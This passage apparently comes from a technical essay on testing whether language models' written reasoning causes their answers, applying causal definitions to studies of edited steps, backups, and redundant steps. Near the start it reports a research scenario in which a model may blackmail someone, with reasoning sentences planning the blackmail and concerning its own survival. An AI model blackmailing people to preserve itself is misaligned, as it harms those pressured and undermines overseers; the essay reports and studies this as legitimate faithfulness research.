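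A more natural alternative is a step the model might have written itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) returned to the point before a sentence, let the model write new candidates, and kept those with the meaning they wanted. In a scenario where the model may blackmail someone, handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern barely changed how often it did so. Sentences copied from other runs also had little effect. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A small effect from a handwritten edit may therefore be due more to the edit itself than to the step being unimportant.

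Resampling has its own problem with arithmetic. If the model is asked to rewrite "36 + 60 is 96, and one less is 95", it may well produce another correct calculation that still contains the total. Macar and colleagues keep only replacements whose meaning differs enough from the original according to an automatic similarity score, and they resample repeatedly to stop the same idea from returning later in the chain. Such a score could be misleading for arithmetic, since the same sentence with 85 at the end would score as very similar to the original even though it changes the total, which is the only part that matters.

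### Choosing what happens next

After changing a step, an experimenter can ask the model for its answer immediately, keep the later text as it was, or let the model write a new continuation. Bogdan and colleagues compared immediate answers with new continuations on difficult mathematics problems. Calculations had the largest effect on immediate answers, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty mattered more when the model wrote a new continuation. A calculation changes the answer the model would give at that moment, but an earlier plan may already have made the calculation inevitable.

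In the run where the total of 36 and 59 comes only from the two written steps, step 1 rounds 59 up to 60 and step 2 adds the tens and units separately. The table shows what happens in this run if we change step 1.

| Replacement for step 1 | What happens next | Answer | Does step 1 make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ask for the answer at once | not 95 | yes |
| Nothing | Keep step 2 | 95 | no |
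| The same step with a total of 85 | Ask for the answer at once | 85 | yes |
| The same step with a total of 85 | Keep step 2 | 85 or 95 | depends on which total the model follows |
| The same step with a total of 85 | Let the model continue | 85 or 95 | depends on whether the model corrects the error |
| Another correct calculation | Any of the three | 95 | no |

Keeping the later text is especially risky if it repeats the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, warns that the way benchmark chains end can distort studies that corrupt a step and measure the loss of accuracy. If a chain ends with "So the sum is 95", the model can copy the total from that sentence however we change the earlier steps.

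Under Halpern's modified definition, keeping step 2 amounts to putting it in the witness set, and letting the model continue amounts to using an empty witness set. Since a dependence may appear under *any* witness set, a negative result from one treatment doesn't rule out causation. Asking for the answer at once removes a second step that was actually there. The modified definition doesn't allow this, but the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions and productive actual causation do.

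The same caution applies to the results of Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026). In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, they read off the model's answer at the end of each reasoning step. They found that the answer often settles suddenly, well before the reasoning ends, and that the remaining steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping the reasoning once the answer had settled shortened chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. So the later steps weren't necessary for the answer, but the answer could still have come from them in the full run.

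*Schrödinger’s CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reports conflicting results from tests of how a model adds numbers. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add numbers such as 111 and 435 in stages, giving 511, then 541, then 546. When they changed a digit in one stage, such as changing "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", the next number reflected the change 39.3% of the time, averaged over the stages. When they let the model continue to a final answer, it carried the error through in 3.3% of the 60 runs they read and explicitly corrected it in 73.3%. They also patched the second addition inside the network. The model's output mostly reflected the change when they patched layers 5 to 19, and was mostly the original number when they patched earlier or later layers. Depending on the test, a researcher could report that the written steps usually, sometimes or hardly ever matter,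 even for the same model and kind of sum.

### Random draws

At each point in a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the computer draws one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a run included step 1 and ended in 95. The probability of 95 was 0.9 with the step and would have been 0.6 without it. We can't tell from these two probabilities whether *this* run would have ended in 95 without the step.

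One solution is to treat the random draws as fixed background. A computer can pick a token by laying the possible tokens along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability, and taking the one where a random number falls. If 95 comes first, it covers 0 to 0.9 with the step and 0 to 0.6 without it. A draw of 0.7 then gives 95 only with the step, so the step was a but-for cause. But if 95 comes last, it covers 0.1 to 1 with the step and 0.4 to 1 without it. The same draw then gives 95 either way, so the step was not a but-for cause, although the model's probabilities are the same in both orders.

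Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to this dependence on irrelevant details. If the computer derives its random numbers from the clock, what the model would have answered depends on what day it is. We also can't recover the missing details from the model's probabilities. In our example, the probabilities imply only that a run ending in 95 had between a 33% and a 44% chance of ending differently without the step. In an example from Beckers, the range is 0 to 100%.

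A *nondeterministic causal model* gives each variable a probability distribution, conditional on the variables that affect it directly, instead of an equation. What happened on the actual run fixes a variable's value only for the actual values of those other variables. Every token in a language model's output depends on all the tokens before it, so if the prompt had been different, the whole output would have been drawn afresh. Beckers proves that, for an actual prompt x with output y and a different prompt x\*:

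P(output would have been y\* if the prompt had been x\*, given x and y) = P(y\* | x\*)

In other words, we can find out what a model might have said to another prompt by running it on that prompt. The theorem concerns changes to the prompt, but the same reasoning applies to changes to a step. We keep the text before the changed step, and the model samples everything after that step again. In our example, the answer would have been something other than 95 with probability 0.4.

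The two approaches give different meanings to "the step caused the answer". With fixed draws, the claim is true or false on each run, and the standard definitions apply unchanged. On Beckers's account, the but-for test yields a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be for the step to count as a cause. Choosing a threshold is inconvenient, but this account seems better suited to explaining a model's reasoning, because the order of tokens on a line is irrelevant to someone asking why a model answered 95. Fixing the draws also works poorly when the length of the text changes. If each position has its own random number, deleting a twenty-token step moves the answer to a position with a different random number.

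Others have proposed a compromise that fixes the random draws but uses a sampling method designed to keep the imagined output close to the real one. Beckers illustrates a consequence with a model choosing among 1,000 equally likely outputs. If the model produced the first, the closeness requirement implies that it would certainly have produced the first from a different input, even if all 1,000 were equally likely given that input too. Such a method would tend to make reasoning steps look less important than they are.

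Many experimenters avoid sampling randomness by making the model always choose the most probable token, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did. But Beckers notes that changing the sampling settings effectively creates a different model, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. Khanzadeh's equations include sampling noise, but regenerating the steps after an edit draws new noise, and one regenerated run isn't enough to separate the effect of that noise from the effect of the edit. Bogdan and colleagues therefore generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

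### Question, chain and answer

With the chain as a single variable, only a few causal structures are possible. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, distinguished four and looked for them in 24 combinations of a model and a task:

| Structure | What affects the answer | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | the chain of thought only | 4 |
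| Common cause | the instructions only, which also affect the chain | 5 |
| Full connection | both | 10 |
| Isolation | neither | 5 |

They kept the question constant and varied the instructions around it by rewording them or suggesting a wrong answer. Isolation is therefore possible, because the answer may come straight from the question. To test the other link, they kept the instructions constant and replaced the model's chain with a correct or a corrupted one.

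On addition, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fit the common-cause structure. GPT-3.5 got 78.2% of sums right with its own chains, 76.8% with correct chains and 76.4% with corrupted ones, but only 22.8% when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. On school word problems, by contrast, corrupted chains reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%. These models date from 2023, and the results may not hold for current ones, but the four structures are still a useful vocabulary.

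*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) tests the links more directly by making a written step conflict with the question and checking which one the solution follows. A model that follows only the question isn't using the step, even if its written reasoning normally looks consistent.

Bao and colleagues describe how a model generally handles a task, not what happened on one run. They also conclude that there is no causal link when they find no significant average effect, so a chain of thought with an internal backup looks like one that the model ignores.

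### Preemption without intermediate variables

Adding a link from the chain to the answer doesn't fully solve this problem. Lee and Bareinboim show why by leaving the two rocks out of the story of Suzy and Billy:

Bottle shatters = Suzy throws or (Billy throws and Suzy doesn't)

If we take Billy's throw for granted, the equation becomes "Suzy throws or Suzy doesn't". This has the same form as the switch and the trainee assassin, so a definition that says the switch is not a cause must say the same of Suzy's throw. Keeping Billy's throw as a variable doesn't help, because the equation is then equivalent to "Suzy throws or Billy throws". This has the same form as the two fires, so Billy's throw counts as a cause even though his rock never hit the bottle.

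A model of the text alone has the same weakness. Let C be 1 if the chain supplies the total of 36 and 59, and suppose the network does the sum internally only if the chain doesn't supply it. Then the answer is 95 if "C or not C". In another run, an opening sentence decides whether the model will round up or add the tens and units separately, and both methods give 95. The sentence only selects a method, but its equation has the same form. Under productive actual causation, neither the chain nor the sentence is a cause. But if we give the chain's two steps separate variables in the first run, each step is a cause. Deleting one step leaves the internal sum switched off, so we may hold it off, whereas deleting the whole chain switches it on.

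Lee and Bareinboim offer two remedies. One is to add variables that trace how the outcome came about. Let B be 1 if the network is able to do the sum, R be 1 if the model takes the total from the text, and M be 1 if it takes it from the internal sum:

R = C
M = B and not R
Answer is 95 = R or M

This matches the full story of Suzy and Billy, so the chain is a cause and the idle ability isn't. But R and M are not in the text, so an experimenter would have to find them among the network's activations.

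The other remedy, as with the trainee's shot, is to describe the outcome in more detail. In Lee and Bareinboim's example, Alice and then Bob send a file to a server. If the server keeps the first file, only Alice caused what is stored there. If it keeps the last, only Bob did, and if it merges them, both did. Someone who records only that the server holds a file can't tell these cases apart. Likewise, an answer of 95 doesn't show which source the model used. If the chain's total is changed to 85, the answer shows which total the model used, but only in the edited run, and the edit may have changed which source the model relied on.

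## Preemption in written reasoning: editing a step can start a backup

Most tests of written reasoning change the text and check whether the answer changes too. If the model has a backup that takes over when the text goes wrong, the answer will stay the same even though the original text produced it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests with this weakness, and researchers still use them. For example, *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used two as its main measures of whether a new training method makes reasoning more faithful.

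### Four ways to test a chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science to algebra. Its chains of reasoning averaged four sentences. Each of their tests checks for a different way a chain could be unfaithful.

| Test | Change to the chain | Inference if the result stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off after each sentence and ask for the answer | The later sentences came after the answer had settled |
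| Added mistakes | Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue | The model may be ignoring the chain |
| Paraphrase | Reword it | The exact wording doesn't carry hidden information |
| Filler tokens | Replace it with rows of dots | Extra computation alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps |

For filler tokens, "the same" means no more accurate than with no chain. Zaman and Srivastava used a stricter version, with three dots, which counts a chain as unfaithful if the answer to that one question stays the same.

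A backup can undermine each of these inferences. After a cut, the model may finish the calculation internally, which it wouldn't have done if the text had continued. After someone inserts a mistake, the model may work out the right number again from the question. If a chain's wording carried hidden information, the model may use the plain meaning instead once someone rewords the chain. Replacing the chain with dots tests whether extra computation is enough without reasoning text, but such computation could still contribute when reasoning text is present. Under the stricter filler test, the chain in the standby run for 36 and 59 would count as unfaithful, even though that chain produced the answer.

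Having a chain of thought changed the model's final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the model sometimes relies heavily on its reasoning and sometimes mostly ignores it. But on the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a chain. At least about 92% of its answers therefore had to match, however much it relied on the chain, so the test could not have found much dependence on those questions.

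Lanham and colleagues describe reasoning as *post-hoc* if the model produces it once the conclusion is already guaranteed. But something can guarantee an outcome without causing it. When Suzy and Billy threw their rocks, Billy's accurate throw guaranteed that the bottle would break, but Suzy's rock broke it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that they can't know whether a chain matches the model's internal reasoning without a separate way to observe that reasoning.

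The same problem affects the best-known result of "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning", that larger models reason less faithfully on most of the tasks. The paper measured how often a model gave the same answer with and without its written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. In a separate experiment on addition, answers also stayed the same more often for larger models and easier sums. This is good evidence that larger models need their written reasoning less, but much weaker evidence that they use it less, because a model can use its written reasoning to reach an answer it could also have reached without it.

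### What a model does with an edited sum

Kang and colleagues, at Brown University, looked for such a backup in GPT-OSS-20B. They chose three-digit addition because the model might be able to do it without writing anything down but might also use the steps it writes. They put the reasoning for 256 sums into one fixed format, based on how the model usually writes it. For 111 + 435, the central part was "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The chain then stated the total twice, and the model gave it as the answer.

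When the researchers changed a number, the next number often stayed the same, even where the model only had to copy the total from the previous line. In those cases, it copied the changed total about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

They also sorted the model's free continuations after an error into four kinds. Two people labelled 60 of the continuations, and a language model labelled all 3,072.

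| What the model did after the error | By hand | By language model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it openly | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried it through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an odd step that cancelled it | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Carried it along but gave the right total anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The hand-labelled sample came from only five sums, each with errors at twelve positions, so the percentages based on the language model's labels may be more representative. Those labels matched the human ones in 57 of the 60 cases.

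In one of the odd steps, the model was adding 252 and 175. It was about to add 100, which the researchers had changed to 500. The model wrote "252 + 500 - 325", which gives the correct 427. It's hard to see why it would subtract 325 unless it already had the total or some way of getting it.

The added-mistakes test treats three of these four behaviours alike because the model still gives the right answer in all three. Kang and colleagues object that openly correcting an error and carrying it through to the answer both suggest that the model is using its text, although only the second changes the answer. They add that even an open correction is ambiguous, since the model may have checked the step or detected a conflict with a total it already had. Either way, the continuation is new reasoning that began with the researchers' error, so it can't show directly how the model would have used the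 original text.

### Two copies of the same number

The number 511 appears twice in the example, as the result of the first addition and as the start of the second. Kang and colleagues changed one copy or both and checked whether the next total changed to match, for instance from 541 to 641.

| Copy changed | Next total matched the change |
|---|---|
| The first only | 9.4% |
| The second only | 21.1% |
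| Both | 100% |

When the copies disagreed, neither had much control over the next total. Kang and colleagues infer that the model then mostly used a third source, probably the two numbers in the question. But those numbers were also there when both copies were changed, and the model followed the copies every time. So the third source seems to be a backup that the model uses when the copies conflict, and changing one copy is enough to cause that conflict. The copies agree in the original text, so the model probably relies on them there too.

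The double edit has limits. It makes the previous equation false, since 111 + 400 is not 611. The researchers also recorded only the next total, in a fixed format, so the model could not stop and write "wait", as it often did when it could continue freely. Still, a researcher who changed only the second copy would have concluded that the number rarely matters.

### Freezing attention as a witness set

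Kang and colleagues then tried to keep the backup from starting. They suspected that an inconsistent number changes the model's *attention pattern*, the set of weights that determines how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. The model would then draw less on that number and more on other sources.

To test this, they recorded the attention patterns from 20 other additions without errors. They then changed the second copy of the number in each of the 256 original sums, as before, and forced the model to use the recorded patterns. As a control, they repeated the experiment with patterns recorded after introducing errors into the same 20 additions.

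| Attention during the edited run | Next total matched the change |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Frozen in patterns from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Frozen in patterns from edited runs | 14.7% |

(The share of open corrections is also 73.3%, but the two figures are unrelated.) The control was needed because forcing any outside pattern on the network might have made it behave strangely. Patterns from edited runs did not make the model follow the changed number more often, so the increase seems to come from something specific to the patterns from unedited runs.

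This procedure closely resembles the modified Halpern-Pearl test, as a small model makes clear. Let N be 1 if the second copy is the original 511 and 0 if it is 611. Let A be 1 if the attention pattern is normal and 0 if it has shifted, and let T be 1 if the next total is 541:

A = N
T = N or not A

The second equation means that the model gives 541 either because it reads 511 or because attention has shifted to a source that leads to 541 anyway. We can now apply the definition step by step:

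1. In the original run, N = 1, A = 1 and T = 1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened, as AC1 requires.
2. If we change N to 0 and do nothing else, A also becomes 0. The backup supplies the total, so T is still 1 and the but-for test fails.
3. If we change N to 0 but hold A at its actual value of 1, the backup stays off. T becomes 0, so AC2 holds, with the attention pattern as the witness set.
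4. N is a single variable, so no smaller part of it could be the cause, and AC3 holds.

Holding the normal attention pattern fixed plays the same role as holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, explain how this separates two paths from the same cause. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a loan decision through salary and through a prejudice about who repays loans. If we hold fixed how reliable the applicant is perceived to be at repaying, any remaining effect of gender must go through salary. In the sum, the number has one effect through its content and another through where the model attends, so freezing attention leaves only the effect of the content.

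Productive actual causation would not allow this witness, because the attention pattern changes when the candidate cause does. The two equations have much the same form as those for the light switch, which this definition doesn't count as a cause. But the definition does allow earlier text as a witness, because changing a later number can't affect that text, and it also lets witnesses take new values. The experiment that changed both copies of 511 is close to a test of that kind. So the two experiments suit different definitions, and both suggest that the number mattered in the original text.

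### Patterns borrowed from other sums

The definition requires the witness to have the value it had *on the run in question*, but Kang and colleagues froze attention patterns from 20 other sums. The 73.3% is therefore an average over combinations of one sum's numbers and another sum's attention, not the share of the 256 runs in which the number was an actual cause.

If the researchers had frozen each run's own unedited pattern, they couldn't have told whether the model followed the changed number because the backup was off or because forcing attention disrupted the model. The natural control would be to freeze the edited run's own pattern, but that reproduces the edited run, so it can't show whether forcing attention is disruptive. Using patterns from other sums gave them a meaningful control, but it meant they didn't hold attention at its actual values. A better experiment would use both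 kinds of pattern and check whether the same runs pass each time.

The patterns are probably similar, since all the chains have the same wording and differ only in their numbers. But Kang and colleagues observed that patterns vary between runs, perhaps because the model uses different attention heads for similar work. Some of the remaining 26.7% may therefore be cases where the borrowed pattern fitted badly, rather than cases where the number didn't matter. The chains also differ from ordinary use because the researchers assembled them in a fixed format instead of taking them exactly as the model wrote them.

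Holding a variable fixed also has a general drawback, which Dyrkolbotn raises in a footnote. It keeps the particular facts of the imagined situation close to the actual ones, but it overrides the equation that normally determines the variable. In a network, this combines activations with attention weights that they would never have produced. Kang and colleagues think this mismatch did damage in some of their tests. Freezing attention patterns from unedited runs generally made the model follow the changed number more often, but it had the opposite effect where the model first copied the final total. The researchers suggest that the original total was available from many sources at that point, and that enough of them survived the damage to outweigh the changed number.

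They also found some support, independent of borrowed attention, for the idea that something like a doubt signal starts the backup. Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's activations that makes it more likely to reconsider. Subtracting this direction at the changed number raised the share of matching totals from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited activations barely pointed in that direction, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

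### Invented names and a false road sign

Kang and colleagues found that editing text can make a step look less important than it was. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane concluded the opposite after studying lookups in Qwen3-4B, where text edits led to the predicted answer more often than patches did (88.2% against 76.9%). Much of this disagreement comes from the difference in tasks.

Their model followed two to six links between made-up names, using a list of facts in the prompt, so it couldn't have learned the answer in training. It could, in principle, have caught a wrong name by repeating the lookup, but the high success of the text edits shows that it rarely did. The researchers had also made sure that the list contained facts about the substituted name, so the lookup could continue from there. By contrast, a model that has learned arithmetic can often work out a sum by itself, so a changed number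 is more likely than a changed name to conflict with a result the model can easily get another way.

Editing a written step can also give it an influence it didn't have in the original run. Consider a driver who knows the way home and pays no attention to a correct road sign. If someone replaced the sign with a road-closure notice, he would turn round. His arrival depends on the sign in the but-for sense, since a different sign would have prevented it, but he never used it. Similarly, a model might follow a short chain of links internally and write the intermediate name without needing it. If researchers change the name, the model reads the new name and continues from it. The test then shows that the text can redirect the model, but not that the text guided it in the original run.

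Some of the results fit this explanation. The gap between the two methods was 20.2 percentage points for two-link chains, where an internal lookup should be easiest, and 6.6 points for six-link chains. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the methods case by case, 111 answers changed as predicted only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch. They recommend treating scores from text edits as upper bounds.

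That recommendation is too broad. It clearly doesn't hold for sums with a backup, where an edit can miss most of the dependence. Even for the lookup task, patching may understate how much the names mattered. The researchers also patched the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt, which the answer must depend on, and this changed the answer as predicted in only 83% of cases. A model also normally uses a written step by reading it, so the result of an edit isn't wrong just because the model read the edited step. The text edit overstates dependence only in runs where the model would not have used the original name.

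### Edited rubrics and checklists

A similar pattern appears in tasks where the reasoning has a fixed structure. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve open models fill in a structure before giving a decision. In one task, the model marked each item of a chemistry rubric as true or false and then gave the student a score. In others, it answered a checklist about a factual claim, wrote a query for a table, or traced the values of variables in a short program. A fixed rule determines which decision follows from each structure, so the researchers could edit an item and know how the decision should change.

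Somov and colleagues first checked whether a model's decision agreed with its own structure, and then whether it also agreed with an edited version of that structure. For fact-checking, the models passed the first check 72% of the time on average, but passed both only 49% of the time. On the program traces, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, passed the first check 74% of the time and both 16% of the time. The researchers conclude that these structures influence decisions but don't reliably determine them.

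The drop seems to be larger when the model has another way to reach the answer. In fact-checking, the models had a good alternative, since they were right 82% of the time without a checklist. The larger Qwen models could probably run the short programs internally. On the chemistry task, where the models scored only 27% without a rubric, the strongest ones lost just 6 to 13 percentage points after an edit. Models that don't follow an edited trace may have ignored the original too, or they may have used it until the edit made it conflict with the program.

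The models followed edits that made a correct structure wrong more often than edits that made a wrong structure right. This can still fit the backup explanation, although a backup that gives the right answer should make corrections easier to follow. The researchers could correct only structures that a model had got wrong. On those questions the model's backup was probably wrong too, so it would have conflicted with the correction.

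The test measures the right thing for someone who wants to control a decision. A doctor who corrects a checklist needs the diagnosis to change, and it doesn't matter to her how the model would have reached a decision from the original list. But the test can give the wrong answer about whether the original checklist explains the original diagnosis.

Somov and colleagues also had the models pass the structure to an external program that calculated the decision. The drop after an edit then fell below three percentage points in most cases. This removes the backup, because the program receives only the structure. Wang and colleagues do something similar inside the network by training the model to rely more on its chain and then blocking the attention that runs directly from the question to the answer. The block is incomplete, because information about the question can still reach the answer through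 the activations at the chain's positions. Both methods make the but-for test more trustworthy by changing the system, so they can't show how the unmodified model used its reasoning while the blocked route was open. Freezing attention at its values from the original run is a less drastic change.

### What unchanged and changed answers show

If the answer stays the same after an edit, it didn't depend on the step in its original form. To conclude that the step played no part, a researcher also has to rule out a backup. As a precaution, Garcia proposes first asking the question without any reasoning. If the model does about as well as it does with reasoning, its success after an edit doesn't show which steps mattered. This check would exclude the easy science questions on which the large model scored 96% with or without reasoning. But it relies on average accuracy, so it can't establish that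 a backup was absent on any single run.

Backups can also appear in the text. Macar and colleagues found that after they removed an important sentence from a chain about blackmail, its content often came back later. When they replaced each sentence only once, all types of sentences seemed about equally important. When they counted only continuations in which the removed idea never returned, sentences that planned the blackmail seemed most important, while those about the model's own survival had almost no effect. If the original chain stated an idea only once, the idea's absence from the later text is a fact about the original run. The modified definition allows this fact to be held fixed as a witness, and doing so requires no access to the network.

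The same caution applies when an experiment on a model's internals changes nothing. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes two failed attempts to control how a model carries digits by changing its activations, and warns that such failures don't show that the network lacks the information.

A changed answer is stronger evidence, since the formal definitions count every but-for cause as a cause. But as in the road sign example, an answer can depend on a step in this way even if the model never used it. The risk is greatest when the edit states an answer. Garcia placed a wrong final answer after correct reasoning, and five models of about 7 billion parameters got almost every question wrong. A model with 32 billion parameters followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. In a smaller model, corrupting the last third of the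 chain lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points once Garcia removed the sentence that stated the answer, so most of the original drop came from the model copying that sentence.

Researchers can reduce this risk by predicting the new answer, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did, and by deleting the step as well as replacing it. If both edits change the answer, the step probably supplied something the model needed. If only the replacement does, the text can influence the answer, but the original step may have been either the source of the answer or a cue the model didn't need. To tell which, an experimenter would have to delete the step while holding the possible backup at the value it had in the original run, which none of these experiments did.

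## Overdetermination among reasoning steps

A chain of thought can contain two steps that each give the model enough to answer, and the model may use both at once. This is overdetermination, and it differs from having a backup, which does nothing until something goes wrong. In the text-only run for 36 + 59, which was overdetermined, removing either step alone left the answer at 95, so a test of single removals identified neither step as a cause.

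### How much of a chain is spare

This problem matters because models repeat themselves often. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, had four reasoning models solve 210 mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions, and kept the chains that ended in the right answer. They cut each chain after its first step, its second step and so on, and made the model answer immediately. On average, the model could already give the right answer with 61% to 93% of the steps still to come, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median chain needed only its first step.

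That doesn't mean the opening step contained the answer, because the shortest chains tested had one step. A question that the model could answer with no steps therefore looks the same as one where the first step was enough. Zhai and colleagues also gave the shortened chains to another model, GPT-4o-mini. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking's chains on the school problems, the spare share then fell from 90.6% to 33.5%. They attribute the gap to Qwen's affinity with its own style of writing, but Qwen may instead have worked out the missing part internally. They distinguish whether a step was "generated in vain" from whether the model still needs it, and their measure addresses only the second question.

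In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) delete the step that seems to matter least, check that the answer is still the same, and then delete another from those that remain, until no more can be removed. On average, this procedure removed 46% of the steps and kept the original answer in 86% of cases. They call the smallest set of steps that preserves the answer the *minimal core*. They warn that when steps can replace each other, each may look unimportant even if the group supports the answer.

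Removing steps cumulatively would show that the text-only run needs at least one of its two steps, but the procedure would then stop and return a core with a single step. If the two steps were equally dispensable, a tie-breaking rule based on their position in the text would decide which one stayed in the core. Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge that a chain can have several minimal cores and don't claim to recover the model's internal computation. A researcher would need to list all the minimal cores to detect overdetermination.

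*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a step by replacing it, having a model write several new continuations, and measuring how many fail. It keeps a step only if the failure rate exceeds a threshold. With Qwen-2.5-72B, this shortened chains for school word problems from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. This is the right test for shortening chains, but it provides less information about the original run, because a new continuation can reach the answer by a route that the original chain didn't take.

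### Necessity and sufficiency in sixteen models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, combined removal with a second test. They removed each sentence of a chain in turn and asked for the answer again. They also showed the model each sentence by itself, together with the question. *Necessity* is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* is the share of steps that bring back the answer alone. Their score is:

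score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

For example, if two of a chain's six steps are necessary and one is sufficient, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. They applied it to 16 models on up to six kinds of task. These are some of the results for GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
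| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |

Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the problems with a chain of thought and 2% without one, yet removing a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this *scaffolding*. They think that writing in steps helps the model, but that the steps are interchangeable and their content doesn't matter. They conclude that people can trust such a model's answers but not its explanations.

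The same numbers would result if the content mattered a lot but appeared more than once. Suppose Kimi states each intermediate result when it calculates it and again when it uses it. Removing either sentence leaves the other, so the necessity of each is near zero even if the model takes every intermediate result from the text. The steps would then together be a cause of the answer, and the chain would be a good explanation of it.

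The score can't account for this, and its second factor makes the problem worse. On the text-only run for 36 + 59, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the score is 0, the lowest possible, although the answer came entirely from the two steps. Checking a sum by a second method would therefore greatly lower a chain's score. Basu and Chakraborty also propose a training method that rewards a model when removing a step changes its answer and penalises it when the answer stays the same. If this training worked as intended, it would discourage models from checking their work.

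They acknowledge that if a model had several working routes to an answer, its reasoning would look decorative even if it used all of them. But they argue that if a model has *k* independent routes, each enough for the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity should be at most 1/*k*. GPT-5.4's necessity was 0.1% when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes to a two-way choice, which is absurd.

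But the calculation wrongly equates the share of routes that a removal disrupts with the share of removals that change the answer. With two independent routes, removing any one step disrupts at most one route, and the other still gives the answer. Necessity is then zero, so two routes are enough to explain GPT-5.4's result. Even if the bound were correct, it would set a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum.

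We would have to change several steps at once to tell whether the steps are interchangeable scaffolding or jointly cause the answer. We could alter an intermediate result everywhere it appears in Kimi's chain and leave the wording unchanged. If the steps jointly cause the answer, the answer should change to match, as GPT-OSS-20B's next total did every time Kang and colleagues changed both copies of a number. If only the chain's form matters, the answer should stay the same. We could also give Kimi a well-formed chain from a different problem. Kimi should still solve most problems if the steps are scaffolding, but few if they jointly cause the answer.

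Neither reading fits the published numbers very well. Kimi's chains on GSM8K averaged 5.5 steps, and it's unlikely that nine sentences in ten each contained enough to solve a problem that took several steps. Since the prompt also included the question, Kimi probably did the rest of the work itself, either internally or by writing new reasoning before it answered. If so, it may also have redone whatever step the removal test took out, and low necessity would be due to this backup rather than to redundant steps. A simple control would be the removal prompt with all the steps taken out. Basu and Chakraborty did measure performance without a chain, but their prompts for this were worded differently and demanded an immediate answer.

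Basu and Chakraborty's software also seems to have had trouble reading the answers. Without a chain, Kimi was scored right on only 3% of the film reviews, and on none in a repeat with three stricter prompts. Guessing would get about half right, so most replies probably contained no answer that the software could read, though Basu and Chakraborty take the repeat as evidence that Kimi cannot answer without reasoning. Unreadable answers may also have inflated the 94-point gain on GSM8K.

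o4-mini's results on the reviews look suspicious too. A single step led back to its original answer only 1.6% of the time, even though the prompt included the review itself. If missing answers counted as changed answers, they would also help to explain its 88% necessity on that task. The software had already caused one such error. On a news classification task, Claude Opus's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5% once Basu and Chakraborty corrected the way they extracted its answers.

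### Testing a step in two contexts

A better way to detect redundant steps is to test each one both with and without the support of the others. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, do this with their *True-Thinking Score*. They take the answer that the model gives after its full chain and measure how probable that answer is immediately after the step in question, under four conditions. The step is either intact or altered, and so are the steps before it. To alter a step, they shift its numbers by up to 3. A step without numbers is dropped. The score is:

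½ × ( |P(intact context, intact step) − P(intact context, altered step)| + |P(altered context, intact step) − P(altered context, altered step)| )

"Context" means the earlier steps, and P is the probability of the original answer. The first difference measures whether the answer depends on the step when the earlier steps are correct. The second measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps contain errors. Zhao and colleagues count sufficiency in a step's favour, whereas Basu and Chakraborty mark a chain down if its steps are sufficient.

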